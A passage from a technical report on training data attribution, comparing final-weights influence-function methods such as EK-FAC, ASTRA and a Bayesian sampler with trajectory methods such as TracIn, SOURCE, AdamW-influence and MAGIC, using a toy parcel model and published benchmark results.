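### What goes in and what stays out

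EK-FAC uses the finished weights, a sample of the corpus, a damping value and the text of the documents to be scored. The sample should match the mixture that the model trained on, because A, S and the eigenvalues are all averages over the sample. Fitting them on encyclopedia articles for a model trained mostly on code will give the wrong curvature. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, fitted EK-FAC to the Pythia language models on a million documents from the models' training corpus, and noted that shifts in the chosen dataset alter EK-FAC's predictions. An outsider therefore needs both the documents and the proportions of the mixture.

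The calculation does not use the order of the data, the learning rates, the optimizer or any earlier weights.

### Errors that better computation can fix

An influence estimate may disagree with retraining because it approximates the inverse Hessian poorly, or because the final weights don't contain the information needed to predict the result of retraining. More computation can fix only the first problem.

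In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a better inverse helps. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it step by step. Let x be the current guess at (G + λI)⁻¹ × query gradient, where I is the identity matrix. Each step multiplies x by G + λI, compares the result with the query gradient, and applies the EK-FAC inverse to the difference to get a correction to x. This requires products with G but no exact inverse.

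The last pairing in the worked example illustrates this, using K-FAC's inverse in place of EK-FAC's. The correct answer is 1/10 = 0.1, but K-FAC gives 1/6, or about 0.167. Multiplying 0.167 by the true value of 10 gives 1.67, which exceeds the query component of 1 by 0.67. Dividing that excess by K-FAC's value of 6 and subtracting half the result from 0.167 gives 0.111. Repeating this correction gives 0.102.

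LiSSA makes similar corrections without the EK-FAC inverse. It can need thousands of steps because nearly flat directions converge slowly, while ASTRA usually took fewer than 200. Stopping LiSSA early acts like extra damping, which does the most harm in those flat directions. When Wang and colleagues kept only the high-curvature directions in two image classifiers, accuracy fell sharply. Approximations that discard low-curvature directions to save memory may therefore lose much of the signal.

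Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on seven combinations of model and dataset, including GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. It beat EK-FAC in almost all of them, with a linear datamodeling score of around 0.5 in many. Averaging influence scores across models trained with different seeds often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, an image classifier, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6 and EK-FAC 0.25. Some of that gap may come from the averaging. ResNet-9 is also an especially hard case for EK-FAC, which needs two further assumptions to handle convolutional layers. Language models do not normally have such layers, so they may gain less.

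For someone who has only final weights, the figure of around 0.5 is more relevant, because averaging over seeds requires several trained models. Even these scores depended on some information about the training run, since Wang and colleagues set the damping from its learning rate and number of steps.

In the parcel model, the influence function can get the sign of an effect wrong even with an exact inverse Hessian. The Hessian is exactly 1, so its inverse has no error. With the batches swapped, the influence function still predicts that removing the 2-day parcel would raise w by 0.5, but removing it in an exact replay lowers w by 0.25, and further computation at the final weights cannot correct the sign.

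### Avoiding the inverse

Kreer and colleagues replace the inverse with sampling. Their method adds random noise to the finished weights many times, in a way that favors weights with low training loss and stays close to the starting point. For each sample, it records the loss on every training document and on the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the document supports the query. The estimated rise in query loss from removing document i is

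covariance of (loss on document i, loss on the query) over the sampled weights

This works because noise moves the weights further along flat directions than along steep ones. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, the covariance of the sampled weights is the inverse of the damped Hessian, where the pull toward the finished weights provides the damping. The leading term of the covariance between losses is then the damped influence function, and further terms account for curvature in the individual losses. In the parcel model at w = 5, with no extra pull, the covariance between the losses on the 2-day parcel and the 6-day query is −0.72, compared with −0.75 from the influence function.

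Unlike EK-FAC, the method works for any type of layer and needs no initial fitting. When Kreer and colleagues scored 400 sequences against 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models they tried, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. They did not measure accuracy in that test. They also tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, this time retraining models as well, and found that the two methods were about equally accurate and EK-FAC was five times faster.

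The result for language models was worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter Pythia model on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. The Bayesian method scored 0.110 after a wide search for good settings, against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain inner product of gradients. They attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling well from a language model's weights, and expect better samplers to close the gap. For now, this is evidence against using the method on language models. The result also gives little support for EK-FAC, since it scored only slightly higher than the inner product, which ignores curvature.

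Sampling is also limited by the final weights, because the samples all come from the neighborhood of the finished model and contain no record of how training reached it.

### Warning signs

An investigator who cannot retrain the model can still look for signs that a set of scores is unreliable.

The ranking can depend on the damping term λ. In the worked example, document Y ranks above X when λ is below 3, and the order reverses when λ is higher, even though the corpus and weights are the same. Researchers have not agreed on a value. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* sets λ to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue, Wang and colleagues used fixed values between about 0.001 and 0.1, and Kreer and colleagues used 0.00000001 for EK-FAC on CIFAR-10. To test for this dependence, one can recalculate the scores with λ ten times larger and ten times smaller,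 which takes little compute. If the top documents change completely, the ranking should not be used to draw a conclusion about any one of them.

Scores should also stay similar when the calculation is repeated. EK-FAC uses a random sample of the corpus and random labels from the model, and an investigator can redraw both. Developers can also retrain the model with a new seed. When Kreer and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with five seeds, the datamodeling scores varied substantially, though those for EK-FAC, the Bayesian method and plain gradient similarity mostly rose and fell together. The researchers suggest that either the score is an unreliable test or influence functions do not capture the real effect of individual examples. Retraining noise could also explain the variation, since they trained only one model on each subset.

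Agreement between two final-weights methods is only limited reassurance, because both can miss the same things. Disagreement is more informative. For a photograph of a lemon, EK-FAC and the Bayesian method assigned opposite signs to the influence of orange pictures. Kreer and colleagues suspect that both are right at different levels of detail, because oranges help a model recognize fruit but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange.

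Large gradients can also dominate a ranking. A garbled or very unusual document may have such a large gradient that it scores highly for almost any query, so it is a sign of this problem when the same few documents top the lists for unrelated queries. A related problem appeared in the 52-billion-parameter study, where sequences whose influence came almost entirely from one or two tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. The researchers flagged these as spurious but did not establish whether they were errors or real effects.

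Dividing out the size of each document's effect can help. Kreer and colleagues do this by replacing covariance with correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. A document with a tiny effect can still have a correlation near 1, so the adjusted scores may help someone find related text but do not measure how much each document contributed.

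## Computing influence along the training run, and where it fails

When a training example moves the weights, later batches can undo, preserve or amplify that movement. Trajectory methods estimate how much of it reaches the finished model. TracIn, the simplest, needs a few checkpoints, while MAGIC, the most thorough, goes back through every step of training. Some of these estimates do badly when researchers check them against retraining.

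### TracIn and SOURCE: a few checkpoints

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, credits an example with the fall in query loss that its gradient produces at the time. The practical version works from saved checkpoints:

score = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × query gradient × training gradient)

TracIn takes both gradients from the same checkpoint. In the parcel model, the true scores for a 6-day query were +3 for the 8-day parcel and −0.59 for the 2-day parcel. With one checkpoint, at w = 3, TracIn gives +3.75 and −0.75, which is quite close. Adding the initial weights as a second checkpoint changes the scores to +15.75 and +2.25.

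The 2-day parcel's score now has the wrong sign because the formula counts its gradient at w = 0, although the run used that parcel only at w = 3. The 8-day parcel's score is far too high because the formula has no term for later training. That parcel's gradient lowered the query loss a lot at first, but the second batch would have produced much of the same reduction without it. Small steps would make both errors smaller, but in a long run the formula would leave out far more later training.

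Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, add the missing term cheaply. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature, the learning rate and each example's gradient as constant within a segment. Their experiments used six checkpoints. For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, SOURCE calculates two quantities along each direction with curvature σ:

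share of an earlier change that survives the segment = exp(−ηKσ)

change in the weights from removing an example in the segment = (1/N) × (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ × the example's average gradient

It then multiplies each segment's change by the surviving shares of all later segments, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the query gradient. The directions and curvatures come from EK-FAC, which is fitted separately at each checkpoint.

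Training soon erases changes in steep directions, where exp(−ηKσ) is near zero, and keeps changes in flat directions. The second quantity is close to the gradient divided by σ + 1/(ηK). SOURCE with a single segment is therefore almost an influence function with damping 1/(ηK). This is a reason to set damping from the learning rate and number of steps, as the ASTRA experiments did.

SOURCE estimates the leave-one-out effect averaged over the random choice of batches, because Bae and colleagues regard the effect of removing an example from one run as noisy and idiosyncratic. In the parcel model, we can treat each of the two steps as a segment, with the 2-day parcel's gradient at −2 in the first and +1 in the second. (Bae and colleagues divide a batch's gradient by its size, so the learning rate of 0.25 becomes 0.5.) SOURCE then predicts that removing the parcel would change w by −0.02. The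 true change is +0.25 in the original run and 0 on average over the two batch orders.

Because of this averaging, SOURCE requires a record of which data each stage of training used, but not the exact data order. It can handle a model that trained on one dataset and then another by counting only the share of the first dataset's changes that survives the second stage. It requires an EK-FAC fit and a new set of document gradients at every checkpoint, which takes about six times as much compute as EK-FAC alone. The main risk is error from gradients and curvature that change quickly within a segment. Using more segments reduces that error but requires more checkpoints.

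### Following every step of gradient descent

SGD-influence, from Hara and colleagues (2019), replaces the segments with the actual steps. "SGD" stands for stochastic gradient descent, the plain optimizer in the parcel model. For an example used at step t of a run with T steps:

score = ηₜ × query gradient at the final weights × (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) × … × (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) × training gradient at step t

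H is the Hessian of the batch at each later step, and each factor I − ηH represents what that step does to an existing change in the weights. The second parcel batch has a Hessian of 2, so its factor is 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and it halves any earlier change. The 8-day parcel's score is

0.25 × (−2.5) × 0.5 × (−8) = +2.5

The true value is +3. The 2-day parcel is used in the last step. Its score is 0.25 × (−2.5) × 1 = −0.625, and its true value is −0.59.

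A factor can also enlarge the change. A curvature of −0.02 would give a factor of 1.005, so the change would grow by half a percent at that step. A curvature above 2/η, which is 8 here, would reverse the change's sign and enlarge it.

Calculating the product exactly requires the weights at every step. As of 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no one who had done this for a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Wang and colleagues, whose definition of run-specific leave-one-out this report uses, made the calculation practical with *data value embeddings*. Each training example's embedding is everything in the formula except the query gradient, so once the embeddings are stored, scoring a new query takes one inner product per example.

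To get the embeddings, the developer saves a compressed gradient for each example during training, then works backward from the last step:

embedding of z = ηₜ × (gradient of z − M × gradient of z)

M is a running matrix that starts at zero. After each step, the algorithm adds to M the outer product of each example's embedding and gradient. An example therefore loses influence when similar examples follow it. For instance, an early document about quantum computing loses more influence if many others follow it than if only a few do, because the later ones would have taught the model much the same thing.

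Even with compressed gradients, Wang and colleagues needed 171 gigabytes to store the embeddings for 1% of the training corpus of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. Computing the embeddings was about 16 times faster than running a leading implementation of influence functions, which has to recompute every gradient at the final weights.

The shortcut replaces each batch's Hessian with the summed outer products of its training gradients. For language models, this replacement is correct on average if the predicted probabilities match how often each token actually occurs, but it can fail badly elsewhere. In the second parcel batch, the gradients are −3 and +1, so the substitute curvature is 9 + 1 = 10 instead of 2. The factor becomes −1.5, which would reverse the sign of the 8-day parcel's influence.

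Wang and colleagues found a high rank correlation with exact replays, but only for a small handwritten-digit classifier trained with plain gradient descent. Their test does not show what happens with a different optimizer.

### The wrong optimizer

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, divides its average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. This can completely change an example's effect. Suppose AdamW trains the parcel model with a learning rate of 0.25, no weight decay, and typical averaging rates of 0.9 and 0.95. On the first step, both averages contain only the first batch, so AdamW divides the gradient by its own size, which gives −1, and multiplies the result by the learning rate. Removing the 8-day parcel changes the gradient from −12 to −4 but leaves this update the same. After the second batch, w is about 0.49 with or without the parcel, whereas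 SGD-influence predicts that removing it would lower w by 1.

This case is extreme because the averages have no history yet. Later in a run, one training example barely affects the average of squared gradients, but AdamW still scales each weight's update differently and spreads each gradient's effect over many steps.

Deng and colleagues derive a formula that includes these effects, *AdamW-influence*. It tracks three changes together: in the weights, in the average gradient and in the average squared gradient. Removing an example produces an initial change in all three, written Z, and each later step multiplies it by a matrix A:

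score = query gradient × weight part of (A_{T−1} × … × A_{t+1} × Z)

A depends on the batch's curvature, the learning rate, the weight decay, the averaging rates and the stored optimizer state. Tracking three quantities takes about three times the memory and compute of the SGD version.

Deng and colleagues then trained four models with AdamW and compared both formulas with exact replays, leaving out 50 or 200 randomly chosen examples one at a time. These are some of the rank correlations:

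| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Perceptron, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
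| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

When they trained the perceptron with plain gradient descent instead, at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula scored 0.707 and the AdamW formula 0.047. The formula needs to match the optimizer. Deng and colleagues consider the wrong optimizer the largest mismatch between existing formulas and real training. Data order and learning rates are easier to get right, because the training log records them.

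However, matching the optimizer is not enough. At a learning rate of 0.001, the corrected score for the perceptron was still only 0.205. The remaining error depended on the learning rate and the number of steps between an example's use and the end of training. Each step adds an approximation error, which is larger for larger steps, and these errors accumulate. For examples used just before the end, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

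In the GPT-2 experiments, doubling the training data and the number of steps roughly halved the corrected formula's score at a learning rate of 0.0001. The score was 0.672 with 512 blocks of 256 tokens and 48 steps, and 0.327 with 1,024 blocks and 96 steps. At a tenth of that learning rate, it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785. Wang and colleagues had proved, under certain assumptions, that the error of the SGD formula stays bounded however long the run is. These results are compatible with the proof, which requires the highest learning rate to shrink as the run gets longer.

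Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to extrapolating along a straight line, but their evidence doesn't fully separate this error from those caused by other approximations. AdamW-influence also uses the gradient-based substitute for the Hessian, and for GPT-2 and Llama the researchers tracked only small random subsets of the weights. More computation could fix the errors from those two shortcuts but not the ones from extrapolation.

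They also offer a way to estimate, without retraining, how much error builds up along the run for each example. The estimate uses the size of the tracked change, the curvature and the optimizer state. On two models that classify digits, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. An investigator could use it to set aside the scores most likely to be wrong, although nobody has yet shown that it works on a language model.

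### MAGIC: an exact derivative

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid these shortcuts by differentiating the whole training program. They give every example a weight in the loss, 1 for normal training and 0 for removal, and calculate

score = −(derivative of the final query loss with respect to the example's weight)

The minus sign makes a positive score mean that removal raises the loss, as elsewhere in this report. The calculation runs backward:

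1. Start with the query's gradient at the end of training.
2. Load the weights, optimizer state and batch from the step before.
3. Calculate how each example in that batch affected the final query loss through this step, and add the result to its score.
4. Convert the derivative with respect to the later state into a derivative with respect to the earlier one, and repeat from step 2.

For plain gradient descent, this gives the same answer as SGD-influence with exact Hessians, so the 8-day parcel again scores +2.5. But it also works for AdamW and any other optimizer whose updates are smooth enough to differentiate.

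Storing every state of a long run would take too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm, REPLAY, that avoids this. It divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. To recreate the other states in a segment, it runs training again from the saved state, dividing the segment into k smaller ones in the same way. This takes about k × log_k(T) stored states and log_k(T) extra passes through training, where T is the number of steps. For a run of 700,000 steps, like Olmo 3's initial training, k = 2 would take about 40 stored states and 19 extra passes, and k = 840 would take about 1,700 states and two extra passes.

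Recreating a state only works if the replay is exact, so MAGIC needs the training code, the starting state, the data order and every random choice. Here is how its requirements compare with those of the other methods, all of which also use the final weights and the training examples:

| Method | Records from the run | Target |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Some checkpoints and their learning rates | Fall in query loss at those checkpoints |
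| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, learning rates, step counts, and the data used in each stage | Average over batch orders |
| SGD-influence | Weights, batch and learning rate at every step | Run-specific leave-one-out under plain gradient descent |
| Data value embeddings | A compressed gradient for each example when the run used it, and the learning rates | Run-specific leave-one-out under plain gradient descent |
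| AdamW-influence | The same gradients, plus the optimizer state at every step and its settings | Run-specific leave-one-out under AdamW |
| MAGIC | Everything needed to replay the run exactly | Run-specific removal of one or more examples |

Each query needs its own backward pass, which in practice costs three to five times as much as training the model. If that ratio held for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, one query would cost between $8 million and $14 million.

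An investigator can combine queries, though, because a backward pass from a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of scores, as Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. One pass could therefore find which documents affected the average loss on a thousand toxic outputs. Chen and colleagues also choose combinations that let them estimate each query's scores using fewer passes than queries. They tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

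### Why an exact derivative can mispredict removal

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny reduction in an example's weight, while removal takes the weight to zero. In the parcel model, the exact derivative predicts that removing the 8-day parcel will raise the query loss by 2.5, and the true rise is 3. Removing both parcels in the first batch has a predicted effect of 3.75 and a true effect of 4.875. The predicted change in w is exact in both cases, so all the error comes from the curvature of the query loss.

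A neural network adds a second source of error. Removing an example changes all the later weights, which changes the later gradients and curvatures, but the derivative uses the gradients and curvatures from the original run. This is why MAGIC's predictions, which Ilyas and Engstrom found nearly perfect for small removals, got worse as they removed more data.

The derivative may also be accurate only for very small changes in a document's weight. Suppose that reducing the weight by ε changed the query loss by 0.01 × sin(1000ε). The derivative at ε = 0 is 10, so it predicts that full removal (ε = 1) would raise the loss by 10. The real change can't exceed 0.01, even though the derivative is correct.

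Standard training can be rough in this way. Engstrom and colleagues found that exact derivatives through ordinary training runs were often infinite and generally unhelpful for improving the training setup. They test for this by training separately on the original data, on slightly altered data, and on data altered twice as much in the same direction. If the second alteration moves most weights the same way as the first, training is smooth enough for derivatives to be useful. For an image classifier, they made training smoother by widening the network, moving its normalization layers and scaling down its output, with little loss of accuracy.

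A developer who plans ahead can make these changes, but they don't help someone investigating a model already trained in the ordinary way, because a smoother run would produce a different model. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest starting the calculation a few hundred steps into training, which they found was enough to make it smooth. The scores then leave out the effect of all the data used before that point.

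### Whole runs and short windows

*MathaMAGICal* tests MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems that require multiplying and then adding. The 200 test problems require adding and then multiplying, an order the training data never contained. Each score is for a block of 512 tokens.

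On the full run of the 86-million-parameter model, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% at each backward step. Growth of 0.5% over 30,518 steps multiplies a number by about 10⁶⁶, far beyond what standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and 44.7% of the blocks had no finite score. Capping the size of the derivative as it moved backward made every score finite, but when the researchers removed random sets of blocks and retrained, the linear datamodeling score was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another.

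Those two figures are weak evidence about exact derivatives, because capping changes the derivative and each figure rests on only 12 retrained subsets, too few to distinguish no relationship from a moderately strong one. The overflow is more informative. The change in the loss from removing one block can't keep growing at such a rate, so a derivative that does must become a poor estimate of that change well before the block's weight reaches zero.

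MAGIC worked much better over short stretches. The researchers took four checkpoints of the 152-million-parameter model, continued training from each for 100 steps, and attributed only those steps. To test the scores, they retrained each 100-step window 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the blocks each time. The median datamodeling score was 0.86 in the window where the model first began to solve test problems and 0.99 in the other three.

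Longer windows failed in the smaller model. With 256 blocks per batch, scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, but were 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400. Windows with 512 blocks per batch scored at least 0.97, and one with 64 scored 0.08. The windows with smaller batches also had more steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether batch size or step count mattered more.

The successful windows were short continuations of training, not pieces of the original run. They used new data, a constant learning rate and batches of 512 blocks, while the 152-million-parameter model had trained on batches of 64. These windows show that MAGIC can predict removals in a short continuation under favorable settings. Whether it could do so for 100 steps of the original run is still unknown.

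The researchers compared MAGIC with one simpler method, the inner product of the query and training gradients at the start of each window. It scored between −0.08 and 0.21 on the six windows where they tried it. This method is a poor substitute for EK-FAC because it ignores curvature and uses the weights from before the window, so its scores are little evidence of how well final-weights methods work. They also planned to test SOURCE, but it exceeded their 24-hour limit.

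### What carries over to another run

Even accurate scores for one run may be of little use for another. When the researchers trained on the same blocks with a different batch size, optimizer or damping setting, the rank correlation between the two runs' block scores was never above 0.09. Between seeds, it was at most 0.08.

Scores from one run are probably a poor guide for a developer choosing which blocks to keep for the next model. As a rough estimate, suppose that each run's scores are the sum of a part common to all runs and a part unique to that run, and that two runs' scores correlate at 0.05. One run's scores would then correlate at √0.05, or about 0.22, with the average over many runs. Reaching 0.7 would take the average of about 20 runs. This isn't a problem for someone investigating a single finished model, because the unique part is a real feature of that model.

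A trajectory score is therefore not necessarily the right standard for judging a final-weights score. If EK-FAC and MAGIC give a block different scores, EK-FAC's score may be wrong for this run but closer than MAGIC's to the average across runs.

Patterns across whole families of data were much more stable. Two of the four arithmetic formats consistently stood out: worked examples, which solve a problem step by step, and primitive facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176. In the window where the skill first appeared, both formats were between 2.1 and 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and they were about equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. Blocks in these formats had strong effects in both directions, so the scores alone were not enough to tell whether either format helped on balance.

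To find out, the researchers removed each family in turn and continued training from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared, with three seeds for each. When they instead removed an equal number of random blocks, the model solved an average of 148 of the 200 test problems. It solved none without worked examples, 126 without primitive facts, 139 without code traces, and about 144 without verbal explanations. Ranked by how much their removal hurt the model, the families fall in the same order as their shares of the most helpful blocks. With only four families, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24. Worked examples were the only family written in the format of the test, so without them the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic. Primitive facts had neither the format nor any two-step problems, but they still came second on both measures.

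## When the two kinds of estimate should agree

An influence function doesn't use the training run, but it can give the same estimate as a method that follows every step. Whether they agree depends largely on how close training came to converging in each direction of the weights. A loss simple enough to solve by hand shows why.

### A fixed quadratic loss

Suppose the average training loss is quadratic, so that its curvature along any one direction, σ, is the same everywhere. Training takes T steps of gradient descent at learning rate η. Each step uses all N examples, and one of them has the same gradient g every time. *Unrolled differentiation*, or unrolling, differentiates the final weights through the recorded training steps. Here it tracks how removing that example changes the weights:

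change after the next step = (1 − ησ) × change so far + η × g/N

The first term is what survives of the existing change, and the second is the new effect of the missing gradient. Starting from zero, T steps add up to

change after T steps = (g/N) × (1 − (1 − ησ)^T)/σ

The undamped influence function gives (g/N) × 1/σ, which is the limit of this formula as T grows. With η = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the multipliers of g/N are:

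| Curvature σ | Unrolling | Undamped influence function | Influence function with damping 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 63.2 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 99.5 | 10,000 | 99 |

Training converged early in the steepest direction, so the two methods agree there. The undamped formula overstates the effect a hundredfold in the flattest direction, because 1,000 steps are too few to move the weights as far as it assumes. Getting within 10% of the predicted effect would take about 230,000 steps.

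The damping in the last column is 1/(ηT). It works because both formulas are close to 1/σ in steep directions and close to ηT, here 100, in flat ones. In between, the damped formula is too low, but by no more than about 23% if the steps are small. Damping can therefore approximate the effect of a finite amount of training. If the learning rate varies, the sum of the learning rates replaces ηT, and a developer can publish that sum without releasing any checkpoints.

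A badly chosen damping value corresponds to the wrong length of training. For example, damping of 0.1 gives 0.91, 9.1 and 10, close to what unrolling gives after only 100 steps.

Statisticians have long known a version of this correspondence. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which acts like damping. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) compares ridge regression with gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps. If training stops when the learning rates of its steps add up to t, the expected error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with a penalty of 1/t.

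The match is not exact, though. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that an exact match requires a separate stopping time for each direction. To reproduce the last column of the table, training would have to stop after about 44 steps in the steepest direction, 693 in the middle one and 995 in the flattest.

The mismatch can change a ranking. Suppose the query gradient is 1 in every direction. Document X has a gradient of 1 in the middle direction, and document Y has a gradient of 0.6 in the flattest direction. Without the factor of 1/N, X scores 63.2 and Y scores 59.7 under unrolling, but X scores 50 and Y scores 59.4 under the damped influence function.

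The same geometric series also appears in software for inverting the Hessian. LiSSA, the slow iterative solver that Wang and colleagues improved on with ASTRA, adds up its terms one at a time, as if training were continuing at the finished weights. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) gives the error from stopping after T such steps:

query gradient × (I − ηH_λ)^T × H_λ⁻¹ × training gradient

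H_λ is the damped Hessian. In that paper's experiments, accuracy rose sharply over the first 200 simulated steps and then leveled off. More simulated steps give a better approximation of the inverse, but they contain no information about how long the real run lasted.

### When an example's gradient changes

The quadratic example held g constant, but a training example's gradient usually changes as the model learns. In the parcel model, the 2-day parcel's gradient is −2 at w = 0 and +3 at w = 5. Suppose each step uses the average gradient of all four parcels and a learning rate of 0.5. The last two columns give estimates of how much removing the 2-day parcel would change w.

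| Steps taken | w | Unrolling | Influence function at the current w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 3.75 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 4.375 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 4.84 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The estimates have opposite signs after two steps but nearly agree after ten, because each later step halves the effect of the early negative gradient.

The unrolled estimate first moves away from its limit of 0.75, then approaches it. Its error grows from 0.75 before training to 1 after the first step, even though that step halves the error in w. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) studies this effect. Under standard regularity conditions, the derivatives eventually converge at the same rate as the weights, but their error can grow first. After three steps, w has covered 87.5% of the distance to its limit, but the influence estimate has covered only 25%.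 A model can therefore look nearly trained while its influence scores are still changing a lot.

### When an example appears once

Language models usually train on most documents only once. In the quadratic example, a single use changes the weights at one step, and each later step multiplies that change by (1 − ησ). At a learning rate of 0.1, the effect halves about every 7 steps in the steepest direction, every 693 in the middle one and every 69,000 in the flattest. If the run used a document at the first of 1,000 steps, the effect remaining at the end is almost zero in the steepest direction, 37% in the middle one and 99% in the flattest.

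As with the two copies of the 8-day parcel, the final weights and the corpus do not reveal a document's position, but they can still support an estimate of the average over all possible positions. Averaging the surviving effects gives

(1/T) × (η + η(1 − ησ) + … + η(1 − ησ)^(T−1)) = (1/T) × (1 − (1 − ησ)^T)/σ

This is the earlier multiplier divided by T, so the same damping works. A single pass is therefore a much bigger problem for questions about one run than for questions about the average over shuffled runs.

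With a fixed quadratic loss, an investigator who had the data order and learning rates could correct each example's score for its position in training without any checkpoints. In a real network, the gradients and curvature also change during training, and correcting for that requires checkpoints from the run.

### How SOURCE reduces to an influence function

Bae and colleagues derived SOURCE, the method that divides a run into a few segments, from a real training run instead of an idealized quadratic. They started with the unrolled derivative, averaged over the random choice of batches. They held the gradient, curvature and learning rate constant within each segment and made two other approximations. They treated the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent, which ignores the correlation caused by the weights changing gradually. They also replaced (1 − ησ)^K,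 the share of a change that remains after K steps, with exp(−ηKσ). This turns the multiplier from the quadratic example into SOURCE's (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ.

Suppose there is one segment and the objective is deterministic, so every step uses the same loss without batch noise. If training continues to convergence, the exponential goes to zero in every direction that isn't flat, leaving 1/σ. Most of a very long segment also lies close to the final weights, so the average gradient and Hessian approach their final values. The result is approximately the ordinary influence function.

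With several segments, the formula also shows how much the early part of a run matters. Suppose a run has three segments of 1,000 steps, each with a learning rate of 0.1 and the same curvature. SOURCE multiplies an example's average gradient in each segment by these amounts, again leaving out 1/N:

| Curvature σ | First segment | Second segment | Third segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
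| 0.01 | 8.6 | 23.3 | 63.2 |
| 0.0001 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.5 |

Only the last segment of the run matters in the steepest direction, so the gradient at the final weights is a good substitute for the gradients along the whole run. In the flattest direction, the first segment matters almost as much as the last, so a final-weights method is accurate there only if the example's gradient hardly changed during the run.

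As a rule of thumb, final weights are enough in a given direction if the gradient and curvature have been stable for several times 1/(ησ) steps, where η is the learning rate and σ is the curvature. At a learning rate of 0.1, that means a few dozen steps for a curvature of 1 and several hundred thousand for 0.0001. An investigator can't ignore the low-curvature directions, because the ASTRA experiments lost accuracy without them.

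### A limit that does not require convexity

The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum. The convergence theorem from Mlodozeniec and colleagues does without that assumption, but it has these conditions:

1. Training uses plain stochastic gradient descent and draws each batch independently from the same fixed dataset.
2. The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
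3. The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the example are bounded, and there is a limit on how fast they change as the weights move.
4. The weights and their response to the example stay bounded during training.
5. The weights converge to local minima, not to saddle points, where the loss curves downward in some direction.
6. At these minima, the example's gradient has no component in directions where the training loss has zero curvature.
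7. The nonzero curvatures at the minima all exceed some fixed positive number.
8. From anywhere near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges to a minimum at a uniform rate. Its distance from that minimum, added up over time, stays below a common limit.

Under these conditions, the unrolled response converges with probability 1 to

(inverse Hessian, using only the nonzero curvatures) × example's gradient + a remainder in the flat directions

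The first part is the influence function. The remainder may never converge, but it is zero throughout training for generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions without unrolling. They assume that the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, which makes weights with lower loss more likely, and that this distribution concentrates on the best-fitting weights. Under further conditions, shifting each sampled model by the influence function is the best small adjustment for approximating models trained without a given training example. One condition is that all best-fitting models have the same loss on that example.

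These results make influence functions much more credible for neural networks that have finished training, but they provide weaker support for using influence functions on language models. The second condition requires training to continue indefinitely. Learning rates proportional to 1/t satisfy it, but a constant rate does not, and neither does a schedule that reaches zero after a fixed number of steps. The theorem also assumes independent batches, which sample each example repeatedly, so it does not cover a single pass through a corpus.

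How close a finite run gets to the limit depends on its flattest directions, because in the proof the gap between the unrolled response and the influence function shrinks at a rate set by the smallest nonzero curvature. For a curvature of 0.0001 in the first table, 99% of the gap would remain after 1,000 steps. More steps would eventually close it, but a developer with a fixed training budget may stop long before then.

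### The objection that the conditions almost never hold

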